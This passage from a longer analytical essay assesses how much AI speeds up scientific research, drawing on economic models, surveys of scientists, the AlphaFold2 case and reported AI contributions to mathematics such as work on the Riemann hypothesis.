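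Anthropic holds the budget constant, so its multiples are easy to compare with the gains from spending more on human researchers. On Jones's assumptions, a funder could match the 1.41-fold speed-up in chemistry by spending 41% more on chemists and their laboratories. Matching the three- to fourfold gain would take three to four times the budget.

### Where the figures of 25 and 100 come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues obtained much larger numbers for biomedicine by collecting speed-ups that others had reported. They found 20 speed-ups in 16 publications, and most fell into one of two groups. The lower group had speed-ups of less than 3 times, while the upper group had speed-ups of more than 10 times for physical tasks and more than 50 times for cognitive tasks. Based on the lower group, they estimated that the AI of 2025 could double the speed of both kinds of work. For the potential of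 far more advanced systems, they chose speed-ups of 25 times for physical tasks and 100 times for cognitive tasks, based on the upper group.

They consider these upper figures conservative because some reported speed-ups are higher still. One system completed a full cycle of computational research, from searching the literature to running the experiments on a computer, in about 8 hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks, which is 150 to 300 times as fast. But doing some cognitive tasks 100 times as fast is weak evidence that AI will do all of them 100 times as fast, especially as developers prefer to publish their successes. Some of the comparisons are also loose. For example, a PhD student reported using a robotic platform to repeat years of earlier work in a week, but someone repeating an experiment already knows what works.

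A large speed-up in one task can produce a much smaller speed-up in the whole project. A commercial laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers says it can generate publishable data in 24 hours instead of three months, which is about 90 times as fast. But it says the time to publication falls only from about two years to one.

The factor of 2 has better support because it is close to what several groups have found in ordinary work. Industry estimates for early drug discovery range from 1.3 to 2, a study of professional writing found 1.7, and GitHub reported 2.2 for programming with its own AI assistant. Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the factor of 2 to their hypothetical 36-month project. If cognitive and laboratory work both go twice as fast but biological waiting still takes three months, the project takes 19.5 months, a speed-up of 1.8.

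They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers whether the upper figures would be realistic for projects they had led. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought 100 was too high. Seven of the eight thought the same about generating hypotheses, and seven thought 25 was too high for carrying out experiments.

Their written comments are mostly about time, money and other people. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another that measuring a treatment's effects after three months means waiting three months. They also mentioned co-authors who respond slowly, machines that don't connect to one another, and upfront costs so high that a laboratory would need "phenomenal trust in results". All eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or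 crucial.

The researchers were less sceptical about paperwork. About half thought very large speed-ups were plausible for ethics approval and for preparing manuscripts, and three of the eight thought so for publication. Hebenstreit and colleagues count all three as cognitive work, although much of the time is spent waiting. They cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, while reviewers typically spend about six hours on a paper in each round. If AI helped reviewers read 100 times as fast, they would save most of those six hours, but authors would still wait almost 17 weeks. Journals could avoid this wait by replacing reviewers with AI. They could also shorten it without AI, for example by paying reviewers to respond quickly.

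Eight people are too few to settle much, and they answered in 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, which weakens their doubts about hypotheses and experiment design but doesn't affect the point about the three-month wait. Optimists could object that Hebenstreit and colleagues assume today's research methods. They deliberately excluded the possibility that simulations could replace experiments, which is where optimists expect much of the gain.

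The eight researchers' projects took six years on average, and cognitive work filled 73% of that time. If AI did all of that work instantly, about 20 of the 72 months would remain, and the projects would go 3.6 times as fast. Anthropic's estimate for the laboratory sciences, three to four times as fast, is almost the same, although it comes from a different kind of evidence. Three to four times is a reasonable estimate of the maximum speed-up when AI does all the thinking and people still do the experiments in the usual way.

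### What scientists say they save

In surveys of current use, people still run the research and AI helps with parts of it. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, combined data from 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research.

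Somebody who works 40 hours a week and saves seven does 47 hours' worth of work in 40, a speed-up of about 1.2. The effect on research alone could be larger. SciNet estimates that researchers spend 63% of their time on teaching, reviewing and other work that isn't research. That would leave about 15 hours a week for research, so spending the seven saved hours on it would increase research time by nearly half.

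Scientists spend some of the saved time checking AI's output. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the savings on this, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it keeps a little over five. The average saving across all scientists is probably lower, because the 637 respondents came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users.

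The same survey suggests that not all of the extra research turns into results. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. Amdahl's law predicts this pattern when AI speeds up thinking but not testing.

A backlog can be useful, because a team with 100 untested ideas can pick better ones than a team with five, but only if AI or the team can tell which ideas are good. Codreanu and colleagues also found a tendency towards safer questions. If Amodei is right that a few major discoveries produce most of the progress in biology, a scientist who tests more ideas but takes fewer risks could contribute less.

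*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), by OpenAI economists, reports estimates for particular kinds of work instead of the whole week. The study analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists in a programme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. In a survey, 251 participants estimated how long the same work, at the same quality, would take without AI. Their average answer across eight kinds of research work was 1.9 times as long (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). They estimated nearly three times as long for writing code and twice as long for developing ideas (许, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 2026, a Chinese account of *Nature*'s coverage).

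A speed-up factor of 1.9 is compatible with a saving of seven hours a week. Somebody who spends eight hours a week on tasks that AI makes 1.9 times as fast would otherwise need about 15 hours for them, so they save about seven.

Both figures rely on scientists knowing how long their work would have taken without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts this. He told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. OpenAI's respondents are probably enthusiasts, since they had applied for more access to ChatGPT and then volunteered for a survey about AI. Even so, about 45% of them said that the time they spend checking or correcting answers limits ChatGPT's value.

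Only 0.4% of the scientists' messages in OpenAI's data asked AI to carry out research by itself from start to finish. The 1.9 is therefore an estimate of the speed-up from using AI as an assistant. It could be a poor guide to the AI route, where the scientist no longer has to read each answer before asking for the next step.

A better test would count finished research. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) comes closer to this, with a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. A fifth regularly used coding agents, AI tools that write and run the code for an analysis. Over the previous six months, these users had started about 10% more data-based projects and posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals.

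The agents may have been too new for the extra work to have reached journals, or they may help more with starting papers than with finishing them. The users could also have already been more productive before they adopted the agents. Anthropic has begun an experiment that gives randomly chosen researchers access to its coding agent, which should distinguish between these explanations better than a survey can.

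### What researchers expect

OpenAI's survey also asked scientists to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and to say how much sooner AI would bring it. The company's headline result is that 98% expect AI to speed up discovery. That total includes anybody who expects a gain of a few months. EconoTimes gives enough detail to work out how the 250 answers were spread:

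| Expected gain | Share of answers | Speed-up this implies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 1 or less |
| Less than 3 years | 25.6% | Up to 1.4 |
| 3 to 6 years | 50.4% | 1.4 to 2.5 |
| 7 to 10 years | 21.6% | 3.3 or more |

The typical respondent therefore expects the discovery in four to seven years instead of ten. This is a much smaller speed-up than a reader might infer from "98%", even though the respondents liked AI enough to sign up for more of it. About a fifth expect a far larger gain, in a range that extends to ten years, which would make the discovery immediate.

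It is hard to know how reliable these answers are. Each respondent had to guess both how good AI will become and what would still hold up the discovery at that point. Their most common reason for expecting faster discovery was that AI completes research tasks sooner, and bottlenecks reduce that kind of gain most. The question was also about discoveries, not about when patients benefit.

The respondents' answers about what limits their work may be more reliable than their forecasts. When OpenAI asked about these limits, 52% chose a lack of time or staff, 44% a lack of funding, and 26% the difficulty of validating or reproducing results. AI can clearly help with the lack of time or staff. But extra money for staff and experiments would help with both that and the lack of funding, and probably with validating or reproducing results.

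Anthropic asked 528 scientists what AI will be able to do, rather than how much it will speed up research. About 40% expect AI to run entire research projects independently by 2030, and about 64% expect it by 2035, while 16% think it will never happen. Most of these scientists work in the life and health sciences and already know AI well. Their answers can't be converted into an estimate of the speed-up, because an AI that runs a project by itself may still have to wait for cells to grow. But they do suggest that many scientists in laboratory fields take the prospect of AI doing research seriously.

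Altman's forecast is far outside the range that most researchers give. If one year of AI-assisted research matched 100 years of progress, a discovery ten years away would take about five weeks. At 1,000 years of progress per year, it would take less than four days. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold speed-up is possible only if the work that AI doesn't accelerate takes up at most 1% of the original time, or 0.1% for a thousandfold speed-up. Jones's formula sets a looser limit, because money can move to the remaining tasks. With θ = −1, those tasks could account for up to 10% of today's spending for a hundredfold speed-up and 3% for a thousandfold speed-up.

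None of the models comes near Altman's claim. Anthropic's highest estimate is a 16-fold speed-up, for fields that do almost everything on a computer. In Hebenstreit and colleagues' model, a biomedical project goes only ten times as fast with both advanced AI and advanced robots. Even Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year. Altman could still be right about some parts of mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory and AI has already solved open problems. For him to be right about medicine, most experiments would have to become unnecessary, not just faster.

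### Why the estimates range from 1.4 to 100

Most of the other figures are compatible, because they describe the speed-up of different things under different assumptions.

| Speed-up | What becomes faster | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.2 | A scientist's 40-hour week, if AI saves seven hours | Scientists' own estimates |
| 1.4 to 2 | A field's output on the same budget, if everyone uses today's AI | Anthropic's model |
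| 1.4 to 2.5 | The arrival of a discovery ten years away | The expectations of half of OpenAI's respondents |
| 1.9 | Research work that scientists do with ChatGPT | Scientists' own estimates |
| 3 to 4 | A laboratory science's output, if AI does all non-physical work | Anthropic's model |
| 10 | A three-year biomedical project with far better AI and robots | Hebenstreit and colleagues' model |
| 15 to 16 | A computational field's output, if AI does all non-physical work | Anthropic's model |
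| 25 and 100 | Single physical and cognitive tasks | High figures from published reports |

One AI system could produce figures at both ends of the table. If it does cognitive tasks 100 times as fast as people but no laboratory work, the 36-month project takes about a year, a threefold speed-up. If it can do only half of the 24 months of cognitive work, people need another 12 months for the rest, and the project takes two years. The speed-up is then 1.5, even though the AI is still 100 times as fast at everything it does. The figure of 100 and Anthropic's 1.41 for today's AI in chemistry are therefore not evidence against each other.

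## What happened when AI took over one task of a whole field: protein structures

Structural biology is the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. AI took over one of the field's tasks in July 2021, when Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, and economists have compared the field before and after. People still do the other tasks, so their comparison is evidence about the tool-assisted route. It is also the best available test of how much bottlenecks limit the gain from speeding up a single task.

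### What a protein structure costs

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, called the protein's structure, which helps determine what the protein does in the cell and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from DNA and have done so for hundreds of millions of proteins, but they have worked out the structures of less than 0.1% of these proteins by experiment.

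In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, researchers first have to produce and purify enough of the protein. They then try to make it form crystals, but there is no reliable recipe for this. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, likes to cite a paper in which "after more than a year, crystals began to grow", according to TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50-year biology challenge* (2025). Finally, the researchers take the crystals to a synchrotron, a huge machine that produces very bright X-rays, and calculate the positions of the atoms from how the crystals scatter the X-rays.

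Determining one protein structure can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) gives a range of $100,000 to $300,000. Most attempts fail. The Protein Structure Initiative, a large programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank, the field's shared archive, for fewer than 3% of the proteins it chose.

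### What AlphaFold2 changed, and what it was built on

Biologists had been trying to predict protein structures from amino-acid sequences for half a century. Since 1994 they have held a contest every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. The organisers treat a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Through 2016, the winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

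In July 2021 DeepMind published the code and 365,000 predicted structures, including almost every human protein. A year later its free database covered more than 200 million proteins. Each prediction comes with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every amino acid, so users can see which parts of the structure to trust.

Jumper said in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026) that a prediction takes five or ten minutes, whereas an experiment typically takes about a year. Prediction is therefore roughly 50,000 to 100,000 times faster for this task. Most of the old work was physical, so AI also let researchers avoid a slow experiment, which Amodei expects to happen more often.

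AlphaFold2 could do this only because people had already determined so many structures by experiment. Jumper says the Protein Data Bank held about 140,000 structures when his team built the system, while Mohnen and Gans put the number used for training at about 170,000. At $100,000 each, 140,000 structures would cost $14 billion. The actual cost was probably lower, since a second structure of the same protein is usually easier than the first, but it was still an enormous investment over 50 years. Laboratories determined the structures for their own research, and from the 1990s they had to share them to publish.

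The archive alone wasn't enough, because every rival team could use it too. An outside group later found that AlphaFold2 beats the first AlphaFold even when trained on only 1% of the data, according to TBPN Digest. Good design can evidently make up for a lot of missing data, though the first AlphaFold fell well short of the accuracy that made its successor useful. Human researchers working directly supplied the training data, the sequence databases and the test that showed when the problem was nearly solved. A field that lacks these may have to pay for them before it can get a system like AlphaFold.

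### Laboratories kept doing the experiments

The rate at which laboratories deposited new protein structures in the archive hardly changed after the July 2021 release, and may even have risen slightly, which suggests that predictions weren't replacing experiments. Hill and Stein counted the structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, about 61,600 after they removed near-duplicates and proteins from the Covid virus. Near the end of that period, more than 60% of new deposits used data that researchers had collected after the release, so they weren't just finishing old projects.

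One possible reason is that structural biologists want to keep doing the work they trained for. But leading journals kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate, which suggests other scientists still find them useful. Predictions also contain errors. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. And AlphaFold2 usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug developer may need to know its shape with a drug attached. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, can model proteins together with drugs and DNA, so it may take over some of this work.

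Researchers used the predictions to make their experiments easier. Working out a structure from scattered X-rays is much simpler when they can start from the structure of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. Before the release, they used this technique for just under half of the proteins that had no similar protein in the archive. Afterwards that share rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, more than half of the structures they solved this way without a close relative in the archive started from an AlphaFold prediction, counting only those with a reported starting point.

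This help comes at the last stage, after the laboratory has purified the protein and grown the crystals. If crystals, staff or money limit how many structures laboratories can finish, speeding up this stage adds few, which would explain why deposits barely rose.

### More basic research, but no sign yet of more drug development

Most people who use protein structures work outside structural biology and want to know what a protein does, what it interacts with or how it contributes to a disease. To find out whether AlphaFold2 sped up this work, Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from a curated database between 2017 and 2024. Only about 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2's release. A prediction added little for those proteins, but it was often the first structure available for the rest.

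Hill and Stein compared how fast the number of papers grew for proteins with and without an experimental structure, leaving out papers that reported structures. The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold2, which is plausible because they did until 2020. After the release, research on proteins without an experimental structure rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on the others. By 2024 the gap had reached 35 to 40%.

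Research on fertilisation shows how a prediction can save years of work. Two groups wanted to know which of about 2,000 candidate proteins on the surface of a sperm helps it attach to an egg. Jumper points out in Google DeepMind: The Podcast's *AlphaFold* (2025) that checking them all by experiment, at a year and $100,000 each, would have taken 2,000 years. It would also have cost $200 million. The groups ran all the candidates through AlphaFold, which picked out one whose function nobody knew. Their experiments then showed that sperm without a working version of that protein reach the egg but don't fertilise it. Agrawal and colleagues' model allows for this kind of gain, in which better predictions cut the number of tests.

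Across all protein research, the gain is much smaller than this example suggests. The increase of 16 to 25% is relative to proteins with an experimental structure, so some of it may be research that moved away from them. Those proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as the other 92% of proteins, which therefore accounted for only about 40 to 55% of the total. AlphaFold2 raised the total by roughly 6 to 14% if all of the increase was extra research and the well-studied proteins gained nothing, but it didn't raise the total at all if the research only moved.

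The cause of the increase is also unclear. If AlphaFold2 alone caused a 35% increase, about a quarter of the 2024 papers on previously unsolved proteins would exist because of it. Yet only about 2% of all protein papers that year cited it. The citation rate was about 50% higher for unsolved proteins than for solved ones, which suggests that AlphaFold2 played a part. But either most scientists who benefited from it didn't cite it, or something else also drew attention to these proteins.

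Early drug development shows no similar increase. One of its first steps is to test whether small molecules attach to a protein, and Hill and Stein found no significant change in the number of published tests on previously unsolved proteins. This is weak evidence, because the estimate is imprecise and companies keep many of their tests secret. The most likely explanation is that companies need more than a structure before they invest in a protein. They also need to know what it does and whether it matters in a disease, and nobody knows this yet for most of these proteins. Papers linking them to diseases had increased sharply by 2024, so more drug development could follow.

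Even then, saving money on structures would hardly affect the cost of a drug. Jumper compares the $100,000 cost of a structure with about $1 billion for a drug, so a free structure would save 0.01%. A larger benefit would have to come from choosing better targets and molecules.

### Did research move towards new proteins or familiar ones?

Mohnen and Gans report a much larger effect on experiments than Hill and Stein do. They studied 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025, comparing those that AlphaFold2 predicts well with those it predicts badly. They measured this by coverage, the share of a protein's amino acids with a confidence score of at least 70. After the release, experimental deposits rose by 41% for a protein with full coverage relative to one with none. But few proteins have coverage near zero, and the difference between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins was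 14%.

The whole increase came from proteins that laboratories had solved before. New structures of these proteins rose by 64% at full coverage, and many showed the protein in a different shape or with another molecule attached. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and a larger share of them were close relatives of solved proteins. Structures with an entirely new fold became rarer. Mohnen and Gans worry that future AI systems will learn from this narrower set of experiments.

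Deposits of well-predicted proteins can rise 41% relative to badly predicted ones without any change in the total. Suppose laboratories deposit 100 structures of each kind a year, then switch to 117 well-predicted and 83 badly predicted. The ratio has risen 41%, but the field still produces 200 structures a year. Mohnen and Gans measure how the two kinds diverge, which can't show whether the field got faster. That requires the total, which Hill and Stein count.

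A simple switch of this kind should also have raised the average confidence score of proteins in new experiments, but Hill and Stein found that the score fell by about one point. In Mohnen and Gans's raw data, too, deposits rose most for proteins with the lowest coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to cryo-electron microscopy, which was improving in the same years and works well for large proteins that are difficult for AlphaFold2. The 41% appears only after they adjust for such differences, so it is less certain than a simple count.

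*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) suggests that AlphaFold2 pushed research towards novel proteins. The share of novel structures in the average project had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than if the decline had continued. The change was concentrated in proteins whose structures AlphaFold2 predicts with confidence and in papers that cite AlphaFold2.

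Much of the disagreement could come from different definitions of "novel". Sun and colleagues group proteins whose sequences are at least 70% identical, and count a structure as novel if nobody had solved a member of its group more than a year earlier. Mohnen and Gans measure the distance to the nearest relative that laboratories had solved before 2017. If an unsolved protein is 60% identical to a solved one, Sun and colleagues would normally count its structure as novel. Mohnen and Gans would say that it adds to what was already known, because proteins that share more than 30% of their sequence almost always fold the same way.

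Both results could therefore be right. Mohnen and Gans find that good predictions made a first structure more likely for proteins closely related to one already solved, and less likely for more distantly related proteins. If AlphaFold2 mostly led laboratories to unsolved proteins with familiar folds, the share of novel structures would not fall under one definition of novelty, while exploration of unknown folds would fall under the other. Nobody seems to have checked this by applying both definitions to the same structures.

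The samples and comparisons also differ. Mohnen and Gans include only proteins that were in the database before 2017, so they miss newly discovered ones. Sun and colleagues look at nearly all deposits, but they compare the years after 2021 with a continuation of the earlier trend, and a decline can stop for many reasons. They acknowledge that laboratories were reopening after the pandemic and that other AI tools appeared at about the same time. Mohnen and Gans's finding on first structures has a similar problem, because one of their checks suggests that part of the decline began before AlphaFold2.

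Findings are more consistent for research outside structural biology. Sun and colleagues examined about 248,000 papers that use structural knowledge and found that, by 2025, the share on genes without an experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. This fits Hill and Stein's result. It also suggests that first structures didn't increase because biologists who can start from a prediction have less need to pay for an experiment.

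### How much faster structural biology became

Scientists who build on AlphaFold2 seem to produce more structures. In a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) compared them with other researchers in structural biology. Those who built on AlphaFold2 submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures but published only 2.5% more papers.

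The study matched researchers on their earlier careers, but the users may still have had more money or ambition to begin with. It also measured use by citations, which are a rough guide. If AlphaFold2 did cause both increases, a bottleneck could explain the gap between them, because a paper also needs biological experiments, interpretation and writing, which AlphaFold2 doesn't do. The users may also have put more structures into each paper.

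The total number of structures can stay almost unchanged even if AlphaFold2's users produce nearly 50% more, because most structures still come from other scientists. According to Sun and colleagues, 20.5% of the structures from 2024 belong to papers that cite AlphaFold2. If the scientists who wrote those papers produced 1.47 times as many structures as they otherwise would have, the field's total was about 7% higher than without AlphaFold2. Hill and Stein could easily have missed an increase that small, because their counts vary from quarter to quarter.

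Jumper's guess is similar. He told Google DeepMind: The Podcast that for structural biology as a whole, "maybe we've made it 10% faster overall". This is an informal estimate, but such a low figure is more convincing from someone with every reason to be proud of the system. By Amdahl's law, if a task becomes almost instant and the field speeds up by only 10%, the task took up about 9% of the field's time. AlphaFold2 answers only the simplest version of the structure question, the default shape of a protein, and researchers still do experiments for the rest, which would explain why the share seems so small for a field devoted to finding structures.

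If progress is proportional to the budget, as Jones assumes, a funder could have achieved the same 10% by spending 10% more on structural biology. But AI predicted the structures in the database faster than researchers could have determined them experimentally on any realistic budget. At $100,000 each, experimental structures for the roughly 500,000 unsolved proteins in Hill and Stein's sample would cost about $50 billion, and structures for all 200 million proteins would cost $20 trillion.

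So far, few of those structures have led to new research, because scientists study only a small minority of proteins. Between 2017 and 2024, only 14% of the proteins in Hill and Stein's sample had even one paper written about something other than their structure. For the rest, the lack of a structure was not yet holding anyone's research back. That could change, since the effects measured by Hill and Stein and by Mohnen and Gans were still growing when their data ended. The speed of the change will depend on how soon people, or other AI systems, can do the experiments that show what these proteins do.

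## Could human researchers reach the same results in principle?

Biologists could determine protein structures by experiment long before AlphaFold2, but far more slowly and at far greater cost. Some critics of the AI companies argue more broadly that people could eventually discover anything AI is likely to discover, so curing diseases or getting cheap energy doesn't require building AI that does research.

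The argument has three premises:

1. A discovery is a fact or a design that somebody can check.
2. People can do every kind of task that finding it involves.
3. With enough time, people and instruments, they would find it.

If all of this is true, no discovery requires the AI route. The human researchers can still use microscopes, computers and ordinary software.

People can check most of the discoveries the public wants from research. A trial can show whether a drug helps patients, and anyone with the right equipment can measure how much energy a battery stores. The idea of checking a discovery fits less well when the aim is to understand something, as in much of mathematics.

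Jones's economic model assumes that people can do every kind of task, and its results would be very different without that assumption. With θ = −1, a team with zero productivity at one necessary task makes no progress, however much it spends on the others, so the speed-up would be infinite if AI could do that task.

Even if people can do every task, they may never try the right steps in the right order, or they may give up. For example, Bernhard Riemann wrote in 1859 that he had put aside the search for a proof of his hypothesis after "some fleeting vain attempts" (quoted in Scott Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

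### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch makes the best-known case that human ability is unlimited. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood.

Deutsch reasons partly from the fact that a universal computer, given enough time and memory, can calculate anything that any other computer can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the steps of any program, so people are universal in this sense too. If thinking is a kind of computation, as he believes, then minds can differ in speed and memory, but notes and machines can make up for both.

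Understanding takes more than calculation, so Deutsch also argues that once a species can create explanations, there is no limit to what it can explain. He compares this to number systems. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their position can express every whole number. In the same way, people can guess at explanations, criticise them and invent new concepts when the old ones fail. In Deutsch's view, claiming that people could never explain some part of nature this way is no better than believing in the supernatural.

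People could in principle do an AI's calculations by hand, but this doesn't help human researchers much. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Claude produced 31 million tokens, or short pieces of text, while working on a problem related to Riemann's. Suppose each token took 200 billion arithmetic operations. A person doing one operation a second would need about 200 billion years to repeat the work, or 14 times the age of the universe. All eight billion people on Earth, working day and night, would need about 25 years. They also wouldn't know what they were calculating, so it would be odd to say they had made the discovery themselves.

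Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything that can be explained is a conjecture. Nobody has found a subject in which people are permanently unable to make progress, but we might not notice such a limit in ourselves, just as a chimpanzee presumably doesn't know that it can't do algebra. Deutsch answers that people create explanations and chimpanzees don't. The history of science supports his view so far, but it can't rule out some further ability that people lack.

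### Memory, search and the burden of knowledge

Even if people can understand every scientific result, they may not be able to find them all. Psychologists estimate that an adult can hold about four items in mind at once. Writing greatly extends memory, but a researcher usually has to suspect that two facts are related before looking at them together. An AI that can take in thousands of pages at once might notice connections that a person would find only by luck.

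Some searches are also far too large for either people or machines to complete. Chemists often estimate that there are around 10⁶⁰ possible small molecules that could be drugs. A computer that had tested a billion billion molecules every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one in 10²⁴ of them. People and AI both have to guess where to look, so their success depends on how good their guesses are. This makes the size of the search a weaker objection than it seems to the idea that people could reach the same results.

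AI has already made a better guess than people in at least one famous case. The Jacobian conjecture, proposed in 1939, is that a certain kind of function is always reversible. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that a large language model had found. According to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, it is a function in three dimensions that sends several inputs to the same output, and it is short enough to fit in a social media post. A student who knows some calculus can check it, and people could have written it down at any time in the previous 87 years.

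In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones describes another obstacle, which is that newcomers to a growing field have more to learn before they can add to it. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but each researcher still masters a shrinking share of what people know. Jones found signs of both responses among American inventors. Later inventors were older when they got their first patent, less likely to switch fields and more likely to work in large teams.

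Deutsch was more optimistic in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). He argued that deeper theories replace many shallow ones, so people have less to memorise. Astronomers, for example, no longer have to learn the elaborate systems of circles that their predecessors used to predict the planets' positions. Jones's data suggest that, for inventors at least, this simplification hasn't kept up with the growth of knowledge.

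Teams can share the burden, but only if their members realise which parts of their knowledge are relevant to each other. Discoveries that combine distant specialities are therefore likely to come late when human researchers do the work directly. They are still possible, because a funder can pay for more training and larger teams. An AI trained on the literature of every field has an advantage in making such discoveries.

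### Which advantages would make AI necessary?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares this gap in intelligence to the one between humans and chimpanzees or elephants.

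Human researchers could in principle match results that AI reaches by working faster, because they could do the same work given more time. They could also match results that AI reaches by running many agents at once, as long as people can divide up the work. In the run that Axios described, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents and took a day and a half. A funder could hire 60 mathematicians for the same problem, though they would need longer and would probably coordinate less well.

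AI could be strictly necessary only if it differed from people in the quality of its thinking, and that difference led to ideas people could never have reached themselves. Deutsch would say that no such ideas exist. One test is whether people can understand an AI's discovery after the fact. If the best mathematicians spent decades on a proof, with all the notes and software they wanted, and still couldn't follow it, that would be strong evidence against Deutsch's view. If they could follow it, that would be weaker evidence in his favour, since following an idea is usually much easier than having it.

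### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to any number x, and if the hypothesis is true, the error is never much larger than the square root of x. Formally, the hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line.

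Human progress on this was slow. In 1974 Norman Levinson proved that at least a third of the zeros are on the line, and over the next half-century others raised that share to 41.6%. In August 2026 an internal version of Claude raised it to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. The 31 million tokens from that run would cost $1,550 at an assumed price of $50 per million, which is less than a typical mathematician earns in a week.

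The result took more than fast routine work. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have provided one. People could still understand the idea, since two of Anthropic's own mathematicians examined the work and related it to earlier research.

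Anthropic didn't expect the technique to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Three months later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude by a different method. They found it in less than six weeks, according to the Chinese outlet 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026). The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, which applies to a family of related functions.

People supplied much of what went into the proof. Alpöge says that he steered the work towards a promising combination of two ideas and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. He describes the argument as a descendant of the method Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) shows that the hardest part combines advanced tools from several branches of number theory. People had developed these tools, but very few could use all of them.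 The burden of knowledge should matter most for problems like this.

There is unusually good evidence about what people could have done without AI. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil published a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had started 12 years earlier and used no AI (Vakil, 2026, *Hurried Announcement*). Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been checking the draft for months, and they had hoped to spend another year polishing it. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems that they had found with the help of AI models, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

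If Masullo or others can fix the problems, people would probably have had a proof by about 2028, so AI brought the result forward by only a year or two. Otherwise, the gain could be much larger. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Without AI, a proof could have taken even longer.

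Funders had no way of knowing whom to pay or whether the work would succeed, and this was a bigger obstacle than cost. At $100,000 a year, 12 years of one mathematician's time costs $1.2 million, which many funders could afford. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof since 2000, but the prize didn't lead to one in the quarter-century before Claude produced a proof.

### A faster algorithm

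A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cheapest way to lay cable between towns. Computer scientists wanted an algorithm that always finds it in linear time, meaning the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) cites research on the problem going back to 1926.

*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Khanna, Putterman and Song, appeared in November 2026. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to check, simplify and clarify the result.

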